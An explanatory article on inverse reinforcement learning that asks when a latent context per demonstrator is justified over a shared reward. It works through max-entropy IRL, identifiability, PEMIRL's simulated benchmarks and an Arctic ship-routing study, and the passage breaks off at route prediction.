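# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrators who differ: when a latent context for each demonstrator is justified over a shared reward

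## The question and the three kinds of reward model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did, such as the routes ships took, the doses doctors gave, or the jobs people held from year to year. An IRL method produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, so that the recorded behaviour is a reasonable way of collecting high numbers. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 2000. Economists were already working on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two traditions together.

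A reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour when conditions are about to change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that economists cannot measure the effect of a cut directly from past data. Rawat and Rust describe how economists instead inferred car owners' preferences from choices made under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other tax rates. The prediction depends on the assumption that the inferred numbers really are preferences.

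That assumption is harder to defend when the record comes from many demonstrators, meaning the people, vessels, animals or other agents whose recorded behaviour goes into the inference. Demonstrators rarely act alike, and a modeller can respond in three ways. The first is to keep a single reward for all of them and treat the differences as noise. The second is to let the reward depend on recorded facts, such as the weather or the type of engine. The third is to give each demonstrator a latent context, a hidden variable that the method infers from behaviour and that changes the reward.

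It is unclear whether a latent context recovers each demonstrator's private aims, although its appeal is that it seems to. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, a study of ships in the Canadian Arctic, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) argue that variation in behaviour does not by itself establish the need for a latent context. They also point out that researchers have mostly tested latent-context models on synthetic benchmarks, where the designers put the hidden differences in. Success on these benchmarks shows that a model can recover hidden variation known to exist, but not whether a given set of real differences calls for a hidden variable.

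### The decision model underneath

Nearly all of this work models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, the situations an agent can be in, and a set of actions a. A transition rule T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward is r(s,a), and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards at later steps. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

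In the textbook version, the best policy picks one action in each state and never any other. This is hopeless for inference: two people in the same recorded state will sooner or later do different things, and a model that gives one of those actions probability zero cannot account for it. Maximum-entropy IRL avoids the problem by assuming that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices spread out:

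E [ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and H is the entropy of the policy in the current state, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The temperature α sets how much the bonus counts. The policy that maximises this total is the soft-optimal policy, and it has a compact form:

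log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and acting soft-optimally from then on. V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing, and subtracting it from Q(s,a) makes the action probabilities add up to one. If there are two actions whose Q-values differ by 2, the agent takes the better one 88% of the time with α = 1 and 62% of the time with α = 4. As α shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the textbook one.

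Fitting reverses this process by inferring the reward from the recorded actions. The method starts with a trial reward, solves for Q and V, derives the policy, and computes the probability of the recorded actions under that policy. Then it adjusts the reward to raise that probability. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the goal or ice thickness, the adjustment for each weight is the feature's total along the demonstrated trajectories minus the total that the model's policy would produce. Fitting stops when the totals match. The name "maximum causal entropy" comes from the principle, set out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), of choosing the highest-entropy probability distribution consistent with the data. The "causal" version conditions each choice only on what the agent could know at that moment. Adversarial IRL approximates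 the same fit for problems too large to solve exactly by training a reward and a policy against each other.

Economists reach the same formula without any bonus for variety. They assume that each agent sees a private shock to the value of every action and picks the best one, so the choice looks random to an observer who cannot see the shocks. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the soft-optimal ones. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, showed that the economists' classic estimator and maximum causal entropy IRL are equivalent when rewards are linear in the features. Because the formula is the same in both cases, the randomness in a fitted model may be real, or it may reflect something the demonstrator knew and nobody recorded.

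### Three rewards side by side

Leaving out the action for brevity, the three models look like this.

| Reward | What it depends on | When two demonstrators can have different rewards in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| r(s) | The state | Never |
| r(s,x) | The state and recorded facts x, such as weather, route or engine type | Only when their recorded facts differ |
| r(s,z) | The state and a latent context z, inferred for each demonstrator | Whenever their behaviour leads the method to infer different values of z |

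The first two are both shared rewards, because each uses one function for everyone. A modeller can also include x in the state. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues do this, describing each state with twenty numbers, nine of which are facts about the vessel. Writing x separately just makes it easier to see where an explanation comes from.

The rewards r(s,x) and r(s,z) have almost the same form, but their second arguments come from different sources. If x is rain, a sceptic can check it in the weather record without looking at the driving. The value of z is inferred from the same behaviour that it is then used to explain.

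*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known version of the latent model. Its reward depends on a context variable (m in the paper, z here), which the method infers from as little as one demonstration. In a navigation task, the context might represent the agent's destination. The method assumes that the states, actions, starting conditions and transition rule do not depend on the context. This is reasonable for simulated tasks in which only the goal varies, but it means that the model treats every difference the context captures as a difference in reward, whatever its actual source.

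### What can make two demonstrators act differently

There are at least seven candidates, and reward is only one of them.

- Recorded circumstances. One ship met ice and the other did not, and the data include the ice.
- Unrecorded circumstances. The demonstrator saw something that the data leave out.
- The demonstrator's own past. Somebody who worked last year may find it easier to get work this year, with no special liking for work. If the state leaves out the history, the effect looks like a trait.
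- Skill. A clumsy demonstrator and a precise one can want the same outcome. A modeller might represent the clumsy one with a higher α.
- Planning horizon or beliefs. One agent looks further ahead than another, or expects an action to have different consequences.
- Chance.
- Reward. The two really do want different things.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unrecorded circumstance. Every doctor correctly chooses Treatment A when a patient's blood pressure is low, as it is for a quarter of patients, and Treatment B when it is high, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Ordinary IRL then suggests that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors act suboptimally, although none of them did. If some doctors see more low-pressure patients than others do, a latent context for each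 doctor would misrepresent this difference as a preference for Treatment A.

The same team tested how far a latent variable can compensate for features missing from the record. They simulated 500 courses of chemotherapy, each with 30 monthly decisions on whether to treat. They fitted a shared reward, froze it, and added to each course the smallest hidden adjustment to the reward that would make the remaining decisions look near-optimal. They repeated this with more and more of the recorded features hidden. The average adjustment had size 0.54 when a single weak feature was missing and 1.65 when only the time step was visible. The simulated expert was the same in both runs, so the increase came entirely from hiding features. Even with only the time step visible, the adjustments raised the share of correctly matched decisions from 88% to 96%.

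That helps anyone who wants to measure missing information, which was the aim, but it is a reason for caution about reading z as intent. Benac and colleagues also note that, in the extreme case, a sufficiently free z can encode a trajectory's whole sequence of actions and so "explain" it perfectly, which is why their method penalises large values of z. The route-choice review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) makes the general point that a learned reward can absorb beliefs, constraints or selection effects when the state leaves something out. A latent context can likewise absorb any of the unrecorded causes listed above, so finding one does not establish that it represents intent.

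### When a different policy does mean a different reward

Two agents with different policies must, however, have different rewards if both act soft-optimally under the same transition rule T, discount factor γ and temperature α, and the state includes everything that either of them responds to.

With T, γ and α fixed, the equations for Q and V define an update for any reward r. Rawat and Rust explain that this update is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two guesses at Q brings them closer together, so repeated application leads to exactly one solution. The reward therefore determines Q, Q determines V, and Q and V together determine the policy. Two agents with the same reward would have the same policy. These two agents have different policies, so their rewards must differ.

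The reverse does not hold. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any function v of the state whatsoever, the reward

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy, with v as its value function. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one free number for every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002: with the dynamics and the discount factor known, behaviour fixes the reward only up to a function of the state.

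Two demonstrators who behave identically can therefore have different fitted rewards, only because the fitting procedure produced a different v for each. The two rewards would predict the same behaviour under the current transition rule but might predict different behaviour under a new one. So a difference between two fitted rewards means little until the modeller has fixed v in the same way for both or checked that the policies also differ.

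The airtight case also depends on everything it holds fixed, including the discount factor. Suppose two people choose between 10 units of reward now and 12 units one step later, after which the process ends. Both have α = 1 and value the units identically. The first has γ = 0.95, so waiting is worth 11.4 to her and she waits 80% of the time. The second has γ = 0.7, so waiting is worth 8.4 to him and he waits 17% of the time. A model that assumes the same discount factor for both will fit different rewards to them.

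Beliefs cause the same trouble, since an agent chooses according to the T it has in mind. Rawat and Rust treat the policy as the joint product of discount factor, reward and beliefs, and all three can't be recovered from the policy alone without further restrictions. They cite a study of professional tennis players that took the reward as known (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it) and inferred what each server believed about where to serve. Someone who instead fixed the beliefs and inferred the reward could have explained the same serves by concluding that the players enjoy serving wide.

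Differences between demonstrators can even help identify a reward they share. Cao and colleagues show that if two agents are known to have the same reward but differ in discount factor or environment, their contrasting behaviour can identify that reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this result further. Whether a contrast between two agents counts as evidence of two rewards or helps identify one depends on what the modeller allows to differ, which the behaviour alone does not determine.

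### Two drivers and a wet road

An invented example illustrates the three models. Two drivers each make 100 trips between the same two towns, which are connected by a low road along the river and a longer road over the hill. Driver A takes the low road on 82 trips and Driver B takes the hill road on 82, so they appear to have opposite tastes.

Now somebody adds the weather to the record.

| | Dry days: trips by the low road | Wet days: trips by the low road |
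|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 |
| Driver B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

Both drivers take the low road 90% of the time on dry days and 10% of the time on wet days. Driver A happens to work mostly in dry weather and driver B mostly in wet. Once the record includes whether it rained, no difference between them remains, so one shared reward is enough. Let the reward for the hill road be −3.2 in any weather, and the reward for the low road be −1.0 when it is dry and −5.4 when it floods. Each trip involves a single decision, so Q equals r. With α = 1, the low road's 2.2 advantage on dry days gives the 90%, and its 2.2 disadvantage on wet days gives the 10%.

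The usual score for such models is the average log-probability they give to the actions taken, in nats (natural-log units), where higher is better. The plain shared reward r(s) has to treat both drivers alike, so it can score no better than a coin toss, at −0.693. A latent context for each driver raises the score to −0.471. The shared reward with recorded rain, r(s,x), scores −0.325, and adding a latent context to it does not improve the score. Comparing only the first two models would therefore overstate the value of a latent context.

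When the drivers swap shifts, Driver A works mostly in the rain and takes the low road on only 18 trips out of 100. The latent model still predicts 82, so its score falls to −1.44, far worse than the coin toss. The rain model's score does not change.

### A test for a latent context

A latent context is justified if and only if the differences between demonstrators remain after accounting for the recorded facts, they persist across a demonstrator's separate trajectories, and modelling them improves predictions or decisions.

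The two drivers fail the first of these. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues recommend checking it before fitting any latent model, by measuring how much demonstrators differ and in which respects, then measuring again after conditioning on the recorded facts. If most of the variation disappears, they favour a shared reward as the main baseline. They note that transport researchers and econometricians have long distinguished differences that observed covariates capture from those that need random or latent parameters.

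Persistence matters because z is meant to describe a demonstrator, not a single trip. If unrecorded rain had fallen equally often on both drivers, it would make individual trips look odd without making either driver look odd. Persistence can be tested by inferring z from some of a demonstrator's trajectories and scoring it on others. The Arctic study estimated each test vessel's context from three voyages and excluded those voyages from the scoring. This test also rules out a z that has only memorised a sequence of actions, since that sequence is of little use on the next voyage.

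The natural measure for the third condition is held-out log-likelihood, the score from the driving example computed on actions the model was not fitted on. The model has to be compared with a capacity-matched control, which has the same architecture and training budget but no latent context, because a larger model may predict better for reasons unrelated to individual demonstrators. Even if the latent context improves predictions slightly, it may not change any of the decisions the model recommends.

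A latent context can pass all of these tests without representing a preference. Suppose nobody recorded the rain and the two drivers kept their shifts for years. The difference between them would remain after accounting for the recorded facts and recur in each batch of trips, and the latent context would keep its lead of −0.471 against −0.693 on new trips. It would be useful for as long as the shifts lasted, but it would reflect the weather. To attribute the difference to reward, the modeller also needs the stronger assumptions that everyone has the same dynamics, discount factor and temperature, and that the state omits nothing important.

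## Simulated tasks with hidden goals: how a latent-context reward is learned

A simulation can satisfy all of those assumptions. The experimenter chooses what each demonstrator wants, gives every demonstrator the same body and environment, and leaves only the goal out of the recorded state. Any systematic difference in behaviour then comes from a difference in reward, which a latent context can represent. Yu and colleagues tested their method, Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning (PEMIRL), in this favourable setting in 2019. PEMIRL adds a latent context to adversarial IRL.

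### Adversarial IRL

Solving for Q and V after every change to the reward is feasible on a small grid but not for a simulated robot with continuous joint angles. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact solution with two neural networks that train against each other. One is a policy π, which acts in the simulator and produces trajectories. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs the probability that they came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. The discriminator has a particular form:

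D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / ( exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) )

Training the discriminator changes only f, because the policy's probability π(a|s) enters the formula as a known number. Whatever the discriminator learns about the demonstrators is therefore stored in f.

The policy receives log D − log(1 − D) for each action it takes. Since 1 − D equals π/(exp(f) + π), the denominators cancel, leaving f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is the entropy bonus, so the policy maximises the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1 and f as the reward.

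Suppose the demonstrators turn left at a junction half the time and the policy turns left a quarter of the time. For the best discriminator, the probability that a left turn came from a demonstrator is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. The policy then receives a reward of 0.69 for turning left and −0.41 for turning right, so it learns to turn left more often. Once it turns left half the time, D is 0.5 for both turns and the reward for each is zero.

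Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method, also trains a policy against a discriminator, but doesn't restrict the discriminator's form. When the GAIL policy matches the demonstrations, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so its output is useless as a reward. The discriminator in adversarial IRL also outputs 0.5 at that point, but f still differs from action to action.

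Reading f as the reward, however, means valuing an action highly simply because the demonstrators often took it. At the end of training, f equals log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the demonstrators' policy. This is the member of Cao and colleagues' family of rewards with v set to zero. If somebody later builds a wall across the demonstrators' usual route, f will still give that route a high value.

Fu and colleagues dealt with this by splitting f into two parts:

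f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g depends only on the state, and h accounts for the arbitrary function of the state that behaviour cannot determine. They proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the world is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the transitions connect the states richly enough. They then tested the method on the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot. After learning a reward from ants that ran forwards, they disabled and shrank the two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. Under this policy, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and the policy that GAIL had copied from the original ant scored −58.8.

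### Adding the context

All of this fits one reward to everyone. If half the demonstrations show an ant walking forwards and half show it walking backwards, adversarial IRL has to find a single f for both. PEMIRL instead uses three networks that involve a context z:

- an inference network q(z|τ), which takes a trajectory τ and outputs a probability distribution over contexts;
- a reward f(s,a,z);
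- a policy π(a|s,z).

The discriminator keeps its form, with f(s,a,z) and π(a|s,z) in place of the originals.

Adding z as an input is not enough, because training may leave it unused. The discriminator scores one step at a time, so a policy can match the demonstrators' overall mix of steps without reproducing any one demonstrator's whole trajectory. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) reports this problem with GAIL, using recordings of people overtaking another car in a racing simulator, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Plain GAIL learned to pass on the right and then swing sharply to the left, a path that included positions from both kinds of pass but that no demonstrator had driven.

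InfoGAIL, the forerunner of PEMIRL, gives the policy a discrete code and adds a term that rewards trajectories from which a separate network can recover the code. With a two-valued code and 80 unlabelled trajectories, it correctly identified which side the demonstrator passed another car on for 81.9% of the recorded steps, compared with 50% for chance and 55.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But InfoGAIL learned behaviours, not a reward, and the number of code values was fixed in advance. Methods that sort demonstrations into a few discrete rewards face the same choice of number.

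PEMIRL carries this term over to reward learning.

### The mutual-information term

The mutual information between z and τ measures how much seeing a trajectory reduces uncertainty about its context:

I(z;τ) = E [ log p(z|τ) − log p(z) ]

Here p(z) is the probability of a context before observing the trajectory, and p(z|τ) is its probability afterwards. The average is over contexts and the trajectories that the reward f(s,a,z) would produce. If every context leads to the same behaviour, the two probabilities are equal and I is zero.

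Nobody can compute p(z|τ) directly for a large problem, so Yu and colleagues used q(z|τ) in its place. They started from three requirements. The mutual information should be high, the model's trajectories in each context should match the demonstrations with that context, and q should match the true p(z|τ). They wrote the two matching requirements as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which are zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise:

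minimise −I(z;τ) + E KL( p_E(τ|z) ‖ p_f(τ|z) ) + E KL( p_f(z|τ) ‖ q(z|τ) )

The subscript E marks the demonstrators' distribution and f the one that the learned reward produces. Written out, −I is the average of log p(z) − log p_f(z|τ), and the last divergence is the average of log p_f(z|τ) − log q(z|τ). The unknown p_f(z|τ) cancels when the two are added, leaving log p(z) − log q(z|τ). Training cannot change p(z), so it drops out as well, and the problem becomes:

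maximise −E KL( p_E(τ|z) ‖ p_f(τ|z) ) + E [ log q(z|τ) ]

The KL part is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL for each context, and adversarial IRL approximates it. The other part, the information term, is the average log-probability that q assigns to the context that produced a trajectory.

With two equally likely contexts, the information term is at best −0.693 if the policy behaves the same way in both, because q can do no better than give each context a probability of 0.5. If the behaviour differs so clearly that q gives the right context a probability of 0.99 every time, the term rises to −0.01. The term's gradient also changes the reward, raising f along trajectories that reveal their context better than average and lowering it along those that reveal it worse.

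One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations and use q to infer a context for each demonstration.
2. Run the policy with the contexts from one batch, keeping z fixed throughout each trajectory.
3. Adjust q so that it gives these new trajectories' contexts a higher probability.
4. Adjust f to increase the information term.
5. Adjust f again so that the discriminator better separates the new trajectories from the other batch of demonstrations.
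6. Adjust the policy so that the discriminator separates them less well.

Step 3 uses the policy's trajectories because their contexts are known, whereas the demonstrations have no context labels. Yu and colleagues initialized q by training it as part of a simpler imitation model. They multiplied the information term by 0.1. Like Fu and colleagues, they split the reward into a state-only part and a shaping part, but they added z as an input to both.

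To use the trained model on a new task, an experimenter runs q on one demonstration to estimate z, then inserts that estimate into f to get a reward for the task. The experimenter can then train a new policy on that reward.

### Four simulated domains

Yu and colleagues used four domains. In Point-Maze a point moves around a barrier to a goal, and in Ant a robot walks either forwards or backwards. In Sweeper a robot arm sweeps an object to a target position, and in Sawyer Pusher an arm pushes a mug to a target position. Every domain except Ant had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with different goals. Ant had only two tasks, so it tests whether q can tell two directions apart but not whether q can handle a new one. The demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward, which the experimenters then hid.

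The experiments compared PEMIRL with adversarial IRL without a context and with two imitation methods that infer a context but do not explicitly learn a reward. Meta-IL copies the demonstrated actions given the context. Meta-InfoGAIL adds InfoGAIL's adversarial training. Every method except plain adversarial IRL received one demonstration of the test task. The scores below are average returns under the true reward, and higher is better.

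| Method | Point-Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.4 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| Meta-IL | −6.7 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Adversarial IRL, no context | −18.2 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Random | −51.4 | −55.7 | −259.7 | −106.9 |

The latent context makes a large difference. On Ant, adversarial IRL closes about 18% of the gap between random behaviour and the expert, while PEMIRL closes 88%. But the results give little reason to learn a reward, because Meta-InfoGAIL does about as well as PEMIRL in three of the domains and Meta-IL does slightly better on Point-Maze.

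The evidence for the learned reward comes from a harder test that changed the environment but kept the goal. After the demonstration, the experimenters moved the maze barrier from the left side to the right, so the demonstrated route no longer worked. Every copied policy kept heading for the old gap and scored about −29, as did a new policy trained on the context-free reward. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, against −5.4 for the expert. With the ant's front legs disabled, PEMIRL's reward led to a score of 152.6, compared with 331.2 for the expert and below zero for every other method.

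These results support using z and a reward together. Adversarial IRL had a reward but could not represent which goal a demonstration showed, while the imitation methods had a context but could not find a new way to reach the same goal. PEMIRL could do both. One demonstration supplied only the goal, however, so the new policy still needed 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million with the disabled ant. Policies trained on the true reward needed 4 million and 15 million.

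Yu and colleagues also checked that the information term was necessary. In a separate set of runs on the shifted maze, PEMIRL scored −14.1 with the term and −39.2 without it. They varied the size of z too. The hidden task variable had three dimensions, and PEMIRL scored −10.6 with a one-dimensional z, −14.1 with three dimensions and −15.4 with five. They reasonably took this as evidence that the method tolerates a wrong choice of size. But because the best score came from a z that was too small, a modeller can infer little from a good score about how many hidden quantities the demonstrators differ in.

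PEMIRL can recover planted goals from unlabelled demonstrations, at least in simulation, and the recovered reward can guide behaviour in a changed environment. The experimenters could also score each recovered reward against the true one, which nobody can do with natural data. A method that failed here would be hard to trust elsewhere. But like any synthetic benchmark, these tasks don't show whether drivers, doctors or ships' crews have hidden goals of this kind.

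The benchmark also omits the simplest baseline, a shared reward r(s,x) that takes recorded facts x as input. The experimenters did not give plain adversarial IRL the goal's coordinates as part of the state. With them, a shared reward would probably have done well too, because the demonstrators differed only in their goals. The latent context was necessary because the experimenters withheld those coordinates.

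### Longer tasks and a heavier robot

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to tasks with several stages. Its model, MH-AIRL, has one code for the task, fixed for the whole trajectory, and another for the current skill, which can change at every step. A mutual-information term ties the task code to the trajectory. The skill codes are tied to the trajectory by directed information, a related quantity that accounts for the order of events. The demonstrations have no task or skill labels.

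MH-AIRL outscored PEMIRL in all four test domains. Chen and colleagues also removed the task code from every network to measure its contribution. In a simulated kitchen, where each task was a different sequence of four jobs such as moving a kettle or opening a cabinet, this lowered the score from 352.6 to 84.0, while the expert scored 400. People supplied the kitchen demonstrations, but the researchers still determined the hidden variation by defining the 24 sequences that served as tasks. At test time, they also gave the policy the correct task code instead of having it infer one.

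The walking robot matters more for interpreting z. The robot had to reach the same speeds in the same order in every task, and only its mass varied. Removing the task code lowered the score from 357.6 to 225.5, so the code was useful, but it represented the robot's mass. Someone who saw the same improvement in field data and interpreted the code as a preference would have wrongly concluded that light and heavy robots had different goals.

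### A recoverable context without a hidden goal

The information term rises whenever trajectories reveal z, whatever z stands for, and never compares a trajectory with a demonstration. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) used such a term to train simulated agents without demonstrations or a task. Each episode began with a randomly drawn code, and the agent received more reward when a discriminator could recover the code from the states the agent visited. A bonus for random actions made the behaviours more distinct. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, and an "ant" learned to jump and to walk along curves. The codes were random, though an observer might well attribute a different goal to each behaviour.

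The behaviours can even look alike. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that mutual information is unchanged when its inputs are rescaled, so a very small difference between states can count as much as a large one. When they ran the method of Eysenbach and colleagues on the ant with a continuous code, the ant learned to hold different poses in place. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) reports a policy that seemed to turn clockwise for every code, and explains that a predictor can still tell such skills apart, for example from the height of one limb at a particular moment. Adding noise to the predictor's input helps because it makes such small signals unreliable.

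Unlike these methods, PEMIRL has a KL part that penalises trajectories that do not resemble the demonstrations, so it should not produce flips when nobody demonstrated any. This means z can encode only differences that are present in the data, but real demonstrations always contain some differences, including those due to chance.

In an invented example, two equally good roads connect two towns, and every driver chooses between them at random on each trip. A shared reward that values the roads equally fully explains the data. But if q assigns context L to 99% of the left-road trips and 1% of the right-road trips, and context R to the rest, then 99% of the trips in context L are on the left road. A reward that makes the left road 4.6 units better in context L and 4.6 units worse in context R reproduces the choices in both groups.

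| | Shared reward | Two contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the left road minus the right road | 0 | +4.6 in L, −4.6 in R |
| KL part (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0 |
| Information term (higher is better) | −0.693 | −0.056 |

The model with two opposed tastes therefore does better on PEMIRL's objective, even though no driver has any preference. Reducing the weight of the information term to 0.1 shrinks the advantage but cannot reverse it, because the KL part is equal for both models.

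Testing on another trip by the same driver exposes the mistake. If q infers the context from one trip on the left road, the model predicts the left road next time with a probability of 98%. The driver chooses at random, so the model averages −1.97 nats on the next trip, compared with −0.693 for the shared reward. PEMIRL's training includes no such test. It infers a context separately for each demonstration and does not record which ones came from the same demonstrator. That does no harm in Point-Maze, where each demonstration has one assigned goal, but a method meant to find lasting traits in people or ships needs trajectories grouped by demonstrator.

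Training PEMIRL on demonstrators who all have the same goal would directly test whether z still changes the reward. None of the four domains provides this test, since each contains at least two goals. The closest evidence comes from the Arctic study of real ships, in which Vaidheeswaran and colleagues found that each vessel's z strongly affected the learned reward, even though z mostly repeated facts about the vessel that were already on record.

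## Arctic shipping: a shared reward against a reward for each vessel

In an August 2026 preprint, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues applied PEMIRL to ships in the Canadian Arctic, where nobody knows in advance whether the demonstrators want different things. They also tested a shared reward, the baseline missing from the simulated tasks. It uses the same neural network, which receives the recorded facts about each vessel but no latent context.

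### The voyages

The data come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the transponders with which ships broadcast their position, speed and course. The team selected cargo ships and tankers that sailed between July and October from 2016 to 2024, which gave 3,186 voyages by 202 vessels. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells and rewrote each voyage as a sequence of cells. Each cell covers about 36 km², so one move takes a ship roughly 6 km. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2025) also used hexagons of this size for the Gulf of St. Lawrence.

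At each step a ship can stay where it is or move to one of the six neighbouring cells, and every model gives zero probability to moves onto land. The state contains twenty numbers. Five describe monthly environmental conditions, including sea ice, six give the ship's position and the distance and bearing to its destination, and nine describe the vessel, using data from a shipping registry.

The destination is therefore recorded. In PEMIRL's simulated maze, the experimenters hid the destination, and z had to represent it. In the Arctic, z can only represent different ways of getting to the same place, so it has much less to explain.

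The team trained the models on voyages by 134 vessels, used another 20 vessels for validation, and tested on 41 more. No test vessel appears in the training data, so a model cannot do well by memorising a particular ship's habits. PEMIRL infers z from three voyages per vessel, and the team compared all the models on the 62,127 decisions in the remaining voyages. PEMIRL therefore has slightly more information than the shared-reward models, which do not use those three voyages.

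### Three models and two steps

The comparison has three models.

- MCE-IRL, short for maximum causal entropy IRL, has a linear shared reward, a weighted sum of the state features. It solves for Q and V exactly.
- AIRL, or adversarial IRL, has a nonlinear shared reward, a neural network that takes the same features.
- PEMIRL has the same neural network with eight more inputs, the numbers that make up the vessel's context z.

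A linear reward can make very little use of the nine vessel facts, because they stay the same throughout a voyage and so add the same constant to the reward in every cell. It cannot represent, for example, a large ship that avoids ice a small one would cross, because that requires combining the ship's size with the ice. A neural network reward can combine them, so it can use the recorded differences between vessels without a latent variable.

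AIRL and PEMIRL were each trained for 500 rounds on the same 1,000 demonstrations, with the same layer sizes. AIRL is therefore the capacity-matched control for PEMIRL, and the difference between their scores is the best available measure of what the context adds. The difference between MCE-IRL and AIRL is harder to interpret because both the fitting method and the form of the reward change, so the effect labelled "capacity" combines the two.

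### From nats to percentages

The main measure is held-out log-likelihood, averaged first within each vessel and then across vessels. The exponential of this score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the moves the ships actually made.

| Model | Reward | Score per vessel (nats) | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE-IRL | Linear, shared | −1.852 | 15.7% |
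| AIRL | Nonlinear, shared | −1.441 | 23.7% |
| PEMIRL | Nonlinear, with vessel context | −1.621 | 19.8% |

To compare two models, take the exponential of the difference between their scores and subtract one:

Linear to nonlinear: exp(−1.441 + 1.852) − 1 = exp(0.411) − 1 ≈ +51%

Adding vessel context: exp(−1.621 + 1.441) − 1 = exp(−0.180) − 1 ≈ −16.5%

Both steps together: exp(−1.621 + 1.852) − 1 = exp(0.231) − 1 ≈ +26%

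The last line shows why the control matters. The nonlinear reward by itself improved on the linear model by more than 26%, and adding the context reduced that improvement to 26%. A comparison of only the linear model and PEMIRL would have shown just the 26% improvement, which could easily have been credited to the vessels' hidden preferences.

These percentages are relative changes in the typical probability of a single move, so they do not mean that AIRL predicts 51% more moves correctly. They depend on how the scores are averaged. If every decision counts equally, so that vessels with long records count more, the scores are −1.757, −1.492 and −1.620. The nonlinear reward then raises the typical probability by 30%, and the context lowers it by 12%.

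One ship accounts for much of the difference between 51% and 30%. The linear model's worst score on any test vessel is −5.04, meaning it gave the actual moves a typical probability of about 0.6%. AIRL scored −1.51 on the same vessel. When all 41 vessels count equally, that ship contributes roughly a fifth of the gap between the two models, and without it the gain would be nearer 40% than 51%. A nonlinear reward helps under either average, but the size of the benefit is sensitive to a few ships that the linear model predicts very badly.

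The negative effect of context needs a different explanation, because PEMIRL can represent everything that AIRL can. If z were useless, the network could in principle ignore it and match AIRL's score. PEMIRL did worse, so training must have failed to find that solution. The 16.5% therefore reflects the difficulty of learning a context with this method and this amount of data, not how similar the ships' preferences are. A negative number is no stronger evidence of a shared reward than a zero would have been.

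AIRL still came first, PEMIRL second and MCE-IRL last in several checks. The team inferred z from each vessel's earliest voyages instead of three chosen at random, in case later voyages had leaked useful information. They also excluded 37 test voyages that reached the 512-step limit, and scored the models on a separate set of 168 voyages, mostly by training vessels in later months.

### Routes and new agents

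In next-move prediction, each prediction starts from the ship's recorded position, so a mistake at one step does not carry over to the next. A model that has to produce a whole route must continue from its own predicted positions, so its mistakes can accumulate over the 85 decisions in an average test voyage.

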